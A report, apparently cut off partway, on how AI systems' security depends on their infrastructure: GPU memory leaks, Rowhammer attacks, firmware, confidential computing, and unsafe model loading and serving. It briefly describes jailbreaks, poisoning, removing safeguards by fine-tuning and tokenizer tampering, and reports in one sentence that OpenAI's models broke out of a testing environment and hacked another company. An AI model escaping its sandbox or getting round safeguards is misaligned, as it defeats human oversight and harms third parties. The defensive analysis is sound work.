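# How the Security of AI Systems Depends on Their Computing Infrastructure, and What Developers Must Do to Match Protection to Risk

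## What an AI model runs on, and what an attacker can take from it

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A training process sets the weights, and a program combines them with a user's text to produce an answer. To run, the model needs chips, software, storage, networks and a building with power. The security of an AI system therefore depends both on whether outsiders can fool the model and on whether they can get at the infrastructure it runs on, though people often discuss the two separately.

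Recital 76 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 says that attackers can use training data and trained models, or exploit weaknesses in "the AI system's digital assets or the underlying ICT infrastructure" (ICT stands for information and communications technology). It says developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or medical devices, should provide cybersecurity "appropriate to the risks", taking the infrastructure into account. The recital is part of the Act's preamble, which explains the law but does not itself impose duties. To follow the recital's advice, developers have to know which machines are involved, who runs them, and what an attacker could take from each.

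### One request, from the screen to the building

Few people run a large model themselves. Usually, the model runs on machines that its developer or a hosting company controls, and customers send it text over the internet. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, calls this arrangement Model-as-a-Service. For example, an insurance clerk might ask the company's assistant whether a policy covers a claim.

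The application receives the clerk's question first. It combines the question with a system prompt, the standing instructions the firm wrote for the assistant, and usually with some documents it has looked up. The model then receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces the difference between the firm's instructions, the clerk's question and a stray sentence in a document.

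The next component is a gateway, which checks the application's API key (a long password for programs), counts tokens for billing, enforces rate limits and often screens for forbidden content. Some gateways connect to many model suppliers, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), and such a gateway needs a key for each supplier.

The serving software runs behind the gateway. It batches the clerk's request with other users' requests, because the chips are most efficient when they process many at once, and it caches intermediate results to avoid repeating work. The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and the serving software chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

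This software usually runs in a container, a package that holds a program with its libraries and keeps it apart from other programs on the same machine. The operating system enforces that separation, allocates memory, and uses drivers to give the container access to accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The weights are in the accelerators' memory while the model runs, and a large model needs more than one chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes models spread over tens of chips or more, with the same models served on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Fast links connect the hardware; *Cascade* (2026), which maps much the same layers, lists PCIe and NVLink inside a machine and InfiniBand between machines. All of this hardware is in a data centre with cooling, locks and technicians, and the data centre often belongs to a cloud company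 with which the clerk's employer has no contract.

The answer returns by the same route, perhaps through another filter. By then her employer, a gateway vendor, the model's developer and a cloud company may each have had her question on their machines.

### A training run

Training uses the same lower layers, but engineers, a code repository and a scheduler replace the application and the gateway. The scheduler assigns the job to thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) divides the work into data collection, pretraining (where the model learns to predict text), post-training alignment (where it learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them) and packaging for release. The run saves the model's weights at intervals, as checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out all the progress. These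 checkpoints leave many copies of the model in storage, most of them unfinished.

Much of the material comes from outside the developer's organization. Zhou and colleagues count datasets, checkpoints and the libraries that load them among third-party supplies. They also cite work on web-scale datasets whose indexes list pages by address. When a listed domain expires, anyone who buys it can control what later downloads from it contain. Tampering at this stage is harder to undo than tampering with a running service. An operator can restart a server from a clean copy, but a fault introduced in training is present in every copy of the weights.

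### What is worth taking

An intruder may want quite different things from these layers.

- The weights. Whoever copies them can run the model without having paid for its training. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models for other businesses, listed model weights and datasets among the material that intruders had reached in the autumn of 2026, according to Inc. Russia.
- Training data, including the small sets that customers upload to adapt a model to their own work. These can contain personal records or trade secrets.
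- Prompts and outputs, which hold whatever users typed: contracts, diagnoses, now and then a password.
- Credentials. API keys, cloud account keys and session tokens open further doors, and researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant found intruders combing code repositories and databases for more of them, as Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) relates.
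- Computing time, for which there is a resale market. One thief whom the same researchers traced made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the owner of the stolen keys faced nearly a million dollars in charges. Others want the machines for their own attacks. Symantec caught an attack program that sent its planning work to strangers' unprotected models, an arrangement that keeps the operator anonymous and leaves the owner with the bill, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).
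- Unpublished research methods. A rival who learns how a developer trained a model may be able to build a similar one. People familiar with OpenAI told The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

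Zhou and colleagues also count the model's behaviour as an asset, meaning the policies it is supposed to follow. An attacker who changes those policies deprives the developer of that asset even if no files are missing.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Indian Express that attackers include insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. RAND, an American research organisation, grades attackers by capability in five classes (OC1 to OC5), from amateurs to the most capable states. AI agents also became attackers in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.

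### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long sorted harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, and these categories fit AI well enough. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines AI cybersecurity narrowly as protection against attacks on these three properties of assets across a system's life cycle. Its broader definition adds qualities such as accuracy, human oversight and traceability.

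Confidentiality means that only entitled people can read something. Notion, which makes a workplace notes application, lost the confidentiality of some user chats in the autumn of 2026, although no one broke into its own systems. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which ran models for Notion, and obtained transcripts of users' chats with Notion's assistant. The leak affected fewer than 1% of workspaces. The transcripts contained everything users had typed, though most carried no names.

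Integrity means that data and programs stay as their owner intended. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to some of its servers, which then occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. This was an accident, but an intruder who controlled the same setting could have changed the output in the same way.

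Availability means that the service works when people need it. In October 2025 an automated process at Amazon's cloud business removed every internet address of one regional database service, and the disruption lasted 14.5 hours, according to the company account that Willison (2025) quotes. An AI application that kept its data there was of little use during those hours, even if its model's weights were safe. Thieves can cause similar harm on a smaller scale by using up a firm's quota of model calls.

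### Attacks on the model and attacks through the machinery

Recital 76 gives three examples of attacks on the model itself, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something false or acquires a hidden trigger. In an adversarial attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input that makes it err. For language models, the familiar type is the jailbreak, a prompt that draws out an answer the developer trained the model to refuse. One method in the review by Zhou and colleagues automatically searches for a string of characters to append to a request. Strings found on open models succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 86.6% of attempts and against GPT-4 in 46.9%, though both models are now long out of date.

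The third example is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. A large evaluation that Zhou and colleagues cite found this barely better than guessing for pretraining data, but they consider the small, repetitive datasets that customers use for fine-tuning more exposed.

These attackers don't need to break into the developer's machines. They send text to the model or get text into its data, and the developer can respond with cleaner data, better training and filters. Much research addresses these attacks and defences. Of the 120 studies in the review, 44.2% concern whether a model keeps to its policies, compared with 13.3% for service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability combined. The review included only a sample of the behavioural studies and left out general cloud and hardware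 security, so readers can learn something from these percentages about AI-security research, but little about how well anyone guards a data centre.

An attacker who comes in through the infrastructure can bypass the controls around the model. A thief who has copied the weights, for example, can run the model on machines with no gateway, filter, log or account to suspend. The model's trained refusals remain, but further training can remove them. In an experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, Qi and colleagues stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and never held the weights; a thief would have no supplier inspecting the uploads. The experiment is old and the model was weak by current standards, so the price is no guide to what it would cost to do the same to a newer model. Running a stolen frontier model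 also requires many accelerators, which limits the number of thieves who could use one.

An intruder who stays on the server can change how an AI system behaves without touching the model's weights, for example by rewriting its system prompts. In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall used an automated hacking agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. The agent found a SQL injection flaw, a decades-old type of fault in which a program runs a visitor's input as a database command. Lilli's system prompts were stored in the same database, so an attacker could have silently altered how the assistant worked for 43,000 users, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that CodeWall counted 95 writable system prompts and 46.5 million chat messages.

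Those numbers warrant some caution. *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, by D'Angelo, notes that CodeWall did not publish its exact inputs. It also notes that McKinsey reported fixing the faults within hours and cited an outside forensic investigation that found no evidence of access to client data. D'Angelo, whose company sells AI security tools, classes the case as an ordinary application flaw that happened to reach an AI system. The case matters here because the flaw was in the application, where refusal training could not have fixed it, and because a model cannot detect that its system prompt has been altered.

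Filters are exposed in the same way. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) makes a reasonable case for placing defences in the serving platform, where operators can see all the traffic and adjust rate limits or content filters at once, while changing the model means costly retraining. But an intruder with the operator's rights can switch off those controls just as quickly. The intruder can also change how the server picks each token. A model may assign nearly all its probability to the first word of a refusal, but the user will still see something else if the software discards that word.

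The two kinds of attack do overlap. Researchers used only OpenAI's public interface to recover one layer of the weights of production models for under $20, and suppliers then restricted the features that had made this possible. Crafted inputs can also cause data breaches, as when an instruction hidden in a web page leads an AI agent to send private files to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues cite a test in which such attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent 24% of the time.

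### Why a lower layer can defeat the ones above it

Each layer depends on the one below it to run its instructions correctly, and has few ways to check that it does. Containers are isolated from one another only as long as the operating system enforces the separation. An administrator of that operating system can ordinarily read the memory of every container on the machine, including decrypted prompts and keys. The operating system in turn depends on firmware, the software built into chips and boards. An attacker who breaks into one application gets access to that application and whatever its credentials open, but one who controls the machine gets access to everything running on it and can keep its monitoring tools from detecting the attack.

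Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025 suggest how hard it is to notice interference in the infrastructure beneath a model, which an intruder would also try to hide. Besides the wrong setting, a fault in a compiler (the program that translates a model's arithmetic into instructions for a chip) sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates. A routing error that began on 5 August sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour. Engineers corrected the routing logic on 4 September. Their usual tests had missed the bugs, in part because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake, and their own privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations that would have helped.

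Secure lower layers do not protect a system if an upper layer is insecure, though. CodeWall got into Lilli through the top layer, and no one has reported a fault in the chips or the operating system. Security therefore depends on every layer, and one party rarely owns them all. Even within a single company, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* divides the remedies among data engineers, model trainers, application developers, security teams and several others. The division is sharper between companies. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, customers can deploy 20 by themselves. The other 30 require action by the party that runs the model, and they include every defence that relies on cryptography or special hardware. The clerk's employer can repair its own application and guard its own keys, but it can inspect the operating system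 or the chips beneath the model only if the host allows it.

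## Accelerators, their memory and firmware

A small model leaves much of a large GPU idle, so a company that rents out GPUs has a reason to put several customers on one GPU. Each customer then depends on the chip and its driver to keep the others from accessing its data. Researchers have broken that separation several times since 2024, mostly on cheaper cards than those that run the largest models.

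### How tenants share a GPU

The simplest arrangement is time slicing, in which programs take turns on the GPU. Common schedulers give each program a quarter of a second by default, according to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), and a program's data can stay in the GPU's memory during another program's turn. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs programs from different users at the same time, while its Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the memory into fixed parts, one for each customer. A host can also give each customer a whole GPU, which costs more.

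Time slicing and the Multi-Process Service rely on page tables to keep programs' data separate. A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, and the GPU looks up each address in a table to find the physical location. The driver fills in the tables so that no program's addresses lead to another program's data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as customers' data. Isolation fails if an attacker can alter a table, or if the GPU passes memory from one program to the next without clearing it.

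None of this separates the users of a chat service whose requests go through the same copy of a model. One program handles all their requests, and only its code keeps their text apart.

### Memory left uncleared

Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast working memory called local memory, usually 16 to 64 kilobytes. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), who worked at the security firm Trail of Bits, found that on many GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, a program could read data the previous program had left in local memory. They tested for this by running one program that filled the memory with a known number and another that looked for that number. Google confirmed the same fault on some GPUs from Imagination.

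They then ran a language model with seven billion parameters on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The GPU leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a piece of the model's code, which added up to 181 megabytes for each question. That was enough for a second user of the same machine to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision, even from a different container. The eavesdropper needed a copy of the model, so the attack worked only on open models, but it required no special privileges and left hardly any trace.

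By February 2024, Qualcomm had issued new firmware for some devices, and Imagination had released a fix to its customers in December 2023. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked when Sorensen and Khlaaf retested it in January 2024. AMD was still considering what to do. NVIDIA and Arm said the flaw did not affect their devices. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that earlier academic work on leaks in NVIDIA's chips had alerted the company to the problem.

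Software developers could protect their users without waiting for GPU makers by having every GPU program overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. This is awkward in practice, since the code is often deep inside libraries and a compiler may remove the overwriting because nothing later reads the zeros.

### What one flipped bit can do

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program activates one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. An attacker needs access only to their own rows to corrupt data in the rows beside them. Memory makers added a defence that tracks the rows activated most often and refreshes their neighbours,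 but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

GPUHammer was the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four of its memory banks and found eight bits they could flip. They then used four of these flips against five image-recognition models with weights stored as 16-bit numbers. For each flip and model, they made 50 attempts, each with a different weight in the vulnerable spot, and recorded the worst damage.

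Two of the four flips ruined every model's accuracy. In the worst case, ResNet50's accuracy on the test images fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. With one of these flips, eight attempts were enough to eliminate more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The other two flips never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

The difference comes from the way computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign (s), five for an exponent (e) and ten for a fraction (f). For ordinary values its size is

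(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110 (14 in binary) and a fraction of zero, so its value is 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110 (30), and the value becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768.

The top exponent bit is zero in every weight between −2 and 2. Flipping it generally multiplies a weight smaller than 1 by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005. In the experiment, the two damaging flips hit the top exponent bit, and the two harmless ones hit the fraction. Each layer of a neural network adds up many products, so one weight that is tens of thousands of times too large can swamp all the others and distort the sum that later layers work from.

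The models in this experiment were old and fairly small, and none was a language model. Lin and colleagues also found no bit flip in the most damaging position for 32-bit weights, though they expected a longer search to find one. Language models are vulnerable in a different way. *GPUBreach* cites work by Coalson and colleagues, who needed at most 25 well-chosen flips to make language models answer requests they were trained to refuse.

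### From a flipped bit to control of the server

The attacks of 2026 target the page tables. In GPUBreach, again on an RTX A6000, Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in one of their own program's page-table entries and could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. They copied secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and weights from a language model. They also altered a single branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. This change left the models' weights intact, so an operator who compared them with a clean copy would have found nothing wrong.

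An attacker can also get from the GPU into the server. A GPU exchanges data directly with the server's main memory, and a component called the IOMMU restricts which parts of that memory the GPU can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge, two attacks published in spring 2026, gave the attacker control of the whole machine, but only with the IOMMU switched off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on, because NVIDIA's driver did not check values that the GPU had placed in shared memory before using them. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places in the driver where this check was missing. They recommend that the driver check this data and keep page tables physically apart from customers' data.

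In July 2025, NVIDIA advised users to turn on error-correcting memory, or ECC, The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so the memory controller can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and cut memory bandwidth by up to 12%. It also took up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. Some hosts prefer to avoid these losses, and the GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

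In September 2026 the Toronto group published *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that defeats ECC. They tested four NVIDIA workstation cards of the same generation and caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. The table compares the attacks, using the flip counts that Lin and colleagues collected for the A6000.

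| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Does ECC stop it? | Does the IOMMU stop the host takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Models lose nearly all accuracy | Yes | No takeover shown |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the server | Yes | Yes |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the server | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the server | Yes | Yes |
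| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the server | No | In most cases |

With ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the memory controller detected but could not correct. Each one crashed the GPU and forced a reset. They calculate that an attacker causing about one crash an hour could keep a cloud server out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The GPU also kept running for about ten milliseconds after each error, which was long enough to take over a server whose IOMMU was off.

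Another error involved three flipped bits. With the error-correcting code (ECC), three wrong bits cannot always be distinguished from one, so the controller "corrected" a fourth bit and continued with bad data. The researchers used this error to take over the server with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Their preparations took four days, and the final stage took under two minutes.

New guidance that NVIDIA published in August 2026 advises operators to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review which customers share GPUs, and use data-centre products where security matters more. The guidance is relayed in a security bulletin from OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers. A driver update alone does not remove the fault. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the server, but one of the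 95 errors led past it, so "limit" is more accurate. Operators have a few weeks to act, because the researchers will release their attack code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

The largest models generally run on data-centre GPUs, such as the H100 and B200, which use a different type of memory called HBM. GPUThor caused no flips on the HBM cards that the researchers tested, nor on cards with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. This is some reassurance for developers of frontier models, but I would not rely on it heavily, because researchers raised the number of flips on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, and NVIDIA's notice lists newer generations as possibly affected. A lasting fix would need either memory that counts how often a program activates each row or stronger error correction, which uses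 more memory and bandwidth.

### Firmware and management controllers

A server has firmware on its motherboard, network cards, drives and GPUs, much of it stored in flash memory on the component itself. Administrators who suspect a break-in usually wipe the disks and reinstall the operating system, but this doesn't change the flash memory. Any malicious firmware there would start before the new operating system and could tamper with it as it loaded.

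The GPUThor tests give a small example of this persistence. The A6000 normally retires a faulty row of memory at the next reset, which would have spoiled the researchers' measurements. Because they had full control of their machine, they could rewrite data stored on the card so that it skipped the repair when it restarted. A customer who rents a whole server may have similar control over its components, so the host has to check or rewrite the firmware before the next customer arrives.

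Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own processor and network connection. Technicians use it to restart a server or reinstall its operating system remotely, and it keeps running when the main processor is off. An intruder who controls it can do the same things, and security software on the server can detect little of this. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the controllers on a separate network that neither customers nor the internet can reach, and by installing the manufacturers' updates promptly.

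An update does not always repair the damage. *LeftoverLocals* was a fairly easy case, since Qualcomm's new firmware stopped the leak on the devices it covered. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a harder case in AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Each of these chips contains a small security processor that runs its own firmware. Using only software, the researchers exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts this firmware to run their own code on it, and then read a secret seed from the chip's fuses.

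The chip derives keys from a secret seed that the manufacturer burned into it, and uses them to prove to customers which firmware version it is running. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for a newer version and make an unpatched machine appear updated. New firmware can fix the original vulnerability but cannot change the seed.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use a machine without trusting whoever runs it. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment, which *YAVIN* (2026) defines as an area that stays isolated even if an attacker controls the operating system or shares the machine. A developer can use one to run a model with secret weights in somebody else's data centre, and a hospital can use one to keep its prompts hidden from the cloud company.

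1. The manufacturer builds a secret into the processor, together with start-up code that nobody can change. This is the hardware root of trust.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the next piece before running it. The processor records the hashes. If anyone has altered the firmware, its hash will be different.
3. The customer sends the machine a random number. The processor returns an attestation report, which contains the hashes and the random number, and signs it with a key derived from its built-in secret. The GPU produces a report too. The random number prevents the host from sending an old report again.
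4. The customer's own server checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If everything matches, it releases the key to the encrypted weights, in a form that only the attested machine can open.
5. The protected environment decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection, since the host can read the memory and wiring in between. Users' prompts take the same path.
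6. The GPU decrypts what it receives and does the arithmetic on ordinary, unencrypted numbers, in memory that it blocks the host from reading. It encrypts the results before sending them back.

Remote attestation thus allows someone elsewhere to verify that the environment has loaded only authorised code, as *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (2026) explains. Authorised code can still contain mistakes. For example, the hashes will match even if the customer's own program writes every prompt to an unprotected log.

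Hosts used to have good reason to worry that confidential computing would slow their systems, but on recent hardware the slowdown is small if the system is configured well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on NVIDIA B200 GPUs with Intel's version of the technology, TDX, and compared the same physical machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard serving software with its usual settings lost 30% to 40%.

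Asad and Grunseid trace the loss to two causes. Every operation that the main processor starts on the GPU has a small fixed overhead, which matters less when the server handles many requests together. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds overhead that grows with the amount of traffic, so a model spread over several GPUs can lose more. The GPU's arithmetic speed, power use and memory capacity did not change. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in reporting a low figure. Most operators will start from the standard settings.

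*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two model sizes on the previous generation of GPU. The throughput loss stayed fairly steady, but with protection on, the larger model reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests. A host that tests only under light load could therefore buy too few GPUs.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Data is safest inside the processor. It travels to main memory over a bus, where someone with access to the machine can read or change the signals. Processors with confidential computing therefore encrypt what they send to memory. In 2025 researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that get around this encryption with a device called an interposer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attacker fits the interposer between a memory module and its slot.

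Both attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption, whose output depends only on the data, the key and the memory address. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same encrypted text goes over the bus both times. With TEE.fail, the attacker records this traffic and works out secrets from the repetitions. With Battering RAM, the attacker makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory and uses the overlap to extract protected data.

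The consequences can reach beyond the machine with the interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that attackers using TEE.fail can extract the complete provisioning certification key on Intel's TDX. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker who has it could forge a report for an unprotected machine, and a remote customer might then release its weights to that machine.

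Processor makers generally exclude attackers who can open the case from the threat model for these features. That limit is defensible if the customer fears other tenants or hackers on the internet, but much less so if the customer fears the host, whose employees can open the case. But an attacker must have an interposer installed in each machine, which makes the attack slow to repeat across a data centre with good locks and cameras.

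A proper fix would need new hardware. An earlier Intel product for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of poor performance. *TEE Anchor* argues that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic, and proposes supplementing the chip's attestation with an organisation's endorsement. This would fill a gap, since an ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and its software but not the building or the people around it.

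### What stays exposed on a rented machine

Confidential computing makes it much harder for the host's administrators to read a customer's prompts and weights, but the host can still switch the machine off and see when requests arrive and how much data moves. *GPUBreach* also cites research showing that messages between the processor and GPU can leak information even in confidential mode. Prompt injection works as well inside a protected environment as outside it, because the malicious text comes in with legitimate requests.

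Customers cannot control some important settings. Lin and colleagues rented three of the four cards for the GPUThor tests and could not test ECC on those three because the cloud provider offered no way to turn it on. The host is usually responsible for the IOMMU too. Customers who share GPUs have to ask the host about ECC, the IOMMU and the type of memory the cards use.

A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share that card with other customers. NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns GPUs this way, which prevents the kind of tampering between customers that GPUHammer demonstrated, though nobody has established whether GPUBreach would work there. But a server often holds several GPUs, and a customer who takes over the server from one of them can reach programs that use the others, unless something stronger than containers separates the programs. A customer who rents the entire server doesn't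 share it with anyone, but still relies on the host to have cleaned the firmware after the previous tenant.

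## The software that loads, serves and isolates models

Most of the software that runs between the chips and an AI application comes from public repositories, and often the model does too. A fault in one popular package can therefore reach thousands of organisations at once. *Cloud Threat Highlights*, a review by the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, reports that software supply chain attacks made up 25% of the significant incidents Wiz tracked in the first half of 2026, up from about 10% in the previous six months.

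### Opening a model file

Before a server can run a model, it has to load the weights from a file. For years the usual format was pickle, the standard way of saving objects in Python, the main programming language for AI. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call functions. Model files normally use these calls to create arrays of weights, but an attacker can make a file that calls a function to run a system command. The command runs as soon as a program loads the file, with that program's permissions, so it can read any passwords and keys the program can read.

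The safetensors format removes this danger. It comes from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models and datasets. A safetensors file contains a header listing each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by plain numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, still opens pickle files, but since version 2.6 its loader by default accepts only arrays and a short list of basic types.

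Safetensors covers only the weights. A model usually also comes with configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts between text and the numbered tokens the model works with. Some models include their own Python code. HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, showed that an attacker can change what a model does by editing one entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary file (Holmes, 2026, *Tampered Tokenizers*). The model picks the same token numbers as before, but the edited file turns one of them into different text. In one demonstration, HiddenLayer changed a symbol that appears whenever an AI agent calls a tool, so that every call came with a second, hidden call that sent the machine's passwords to an attacker. In another, a request to list files deleted one instead.

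The attack works with safetensors and two other common formats. It also survives fine-tuning, so every model derived from the tampered one inherits the fault. Existing scanners look for malicious code, but a tampered vocabulary is ordinary text in the correct format. HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner that could detect the tampering.

Holmes recommends that the publisher hash every model file, including the tokenizer, and sign the list of hashes, and that the deployer's system refuse to start a model whose files do not match. Holmes works for ControlPlane, which sells supply-chain security services, but his advice is sound within limits. Signing does less against the attack he considers most realistic, in which someone uploads a poisoned model to a public repository and waits for people to download it, because the attacker can sign the upload too. A signature check helps only if the deployer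 has already decided whose signature to accept. For a well-known open model, the deployer can also compare the tokenizer with the original developer's copy, which takes a few minutes.

### Inference servers and cluster managers

Serving software is also called an inference server, and popular examples include vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's Triton. A server for a large model usually consists of several processes that send one another messages, and many projects use the ZeroMQ library for this. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it. Anyone who can send a message to a process that uses this function can therefore run code on the server, as the author of a malicious model file can, but without having to persuade anyone to download a file.

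Oligo Security found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several other inference servers. Programmers had copied the code from one project to the next. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025. The table shows what each project had done about the flaw by then.

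| Project | Date of fix | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a new engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format |
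| SGLang | None complete | Made partial fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Left this research software vulnerable |

Switching to a data-only format is the most thorough fix, because a message can then no longer contain code. A secret key keeps strangers out, but an intruder who steals the key from one machine may still be able to attack the others. Operators who continued to use vLLM's old engine still had the flaw.

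The flaw's severity depends largely on whether outsiders can reach the server's internal ports. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the original flaw in Meta's software, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. Other software also uses ZeroMQ, so the number of exposed AI servers must be lower, but Oligo did not give that number. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks.

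In August 2025, Wiz researchers reported that an error message in NVIDIA's Triton server revealed the name of a private region of memory that the server's processes share. With that name, a stranger could use one of Triton's public functions to read and write that memory, and from there take over the server. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in an update.

An update cannot help if the software is working as its developers intended. Ray, which spreads computing jobs over many machines, traditionally ran any job that reached its control port without asking for a password, because its developers expected operators to keep it on a private network. Many operators did not, and in a campaign that Oligo calls ShadowRay, attackers used the GPUs in exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Operators have to close the port to outsiders and require a login.

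Newer tools have the same problem. MCP servers, which connect AI models to a company's databases and other software, often hold credentials for several systems at once. Wiz found MCP servers that required no login in hundreds of cloud environments. More than a third of them returned real data to anonymous callers, including, in one case, a named person's retirement-account balance.

### Containers and virtual machines

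An attacker who gets code running on an inference server is usually still inside a container. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel shows each container only its own files, processes and network connections, but programs in every container call on the kernel's hundreds of functions. A flaw in any of these functions can let a program escape its container.

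GPUs add to the risk because part of the GPU driver runs inside the kernel with full privileges, and every container that uses the GPU must be able to send commands to the driver. GPUBreach took over servers by exploiting values that this driver did not check. On most AI servers, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit also uses administrator rights on the host machine to give each of these containers GPU access and the right driver libraries when it starts.

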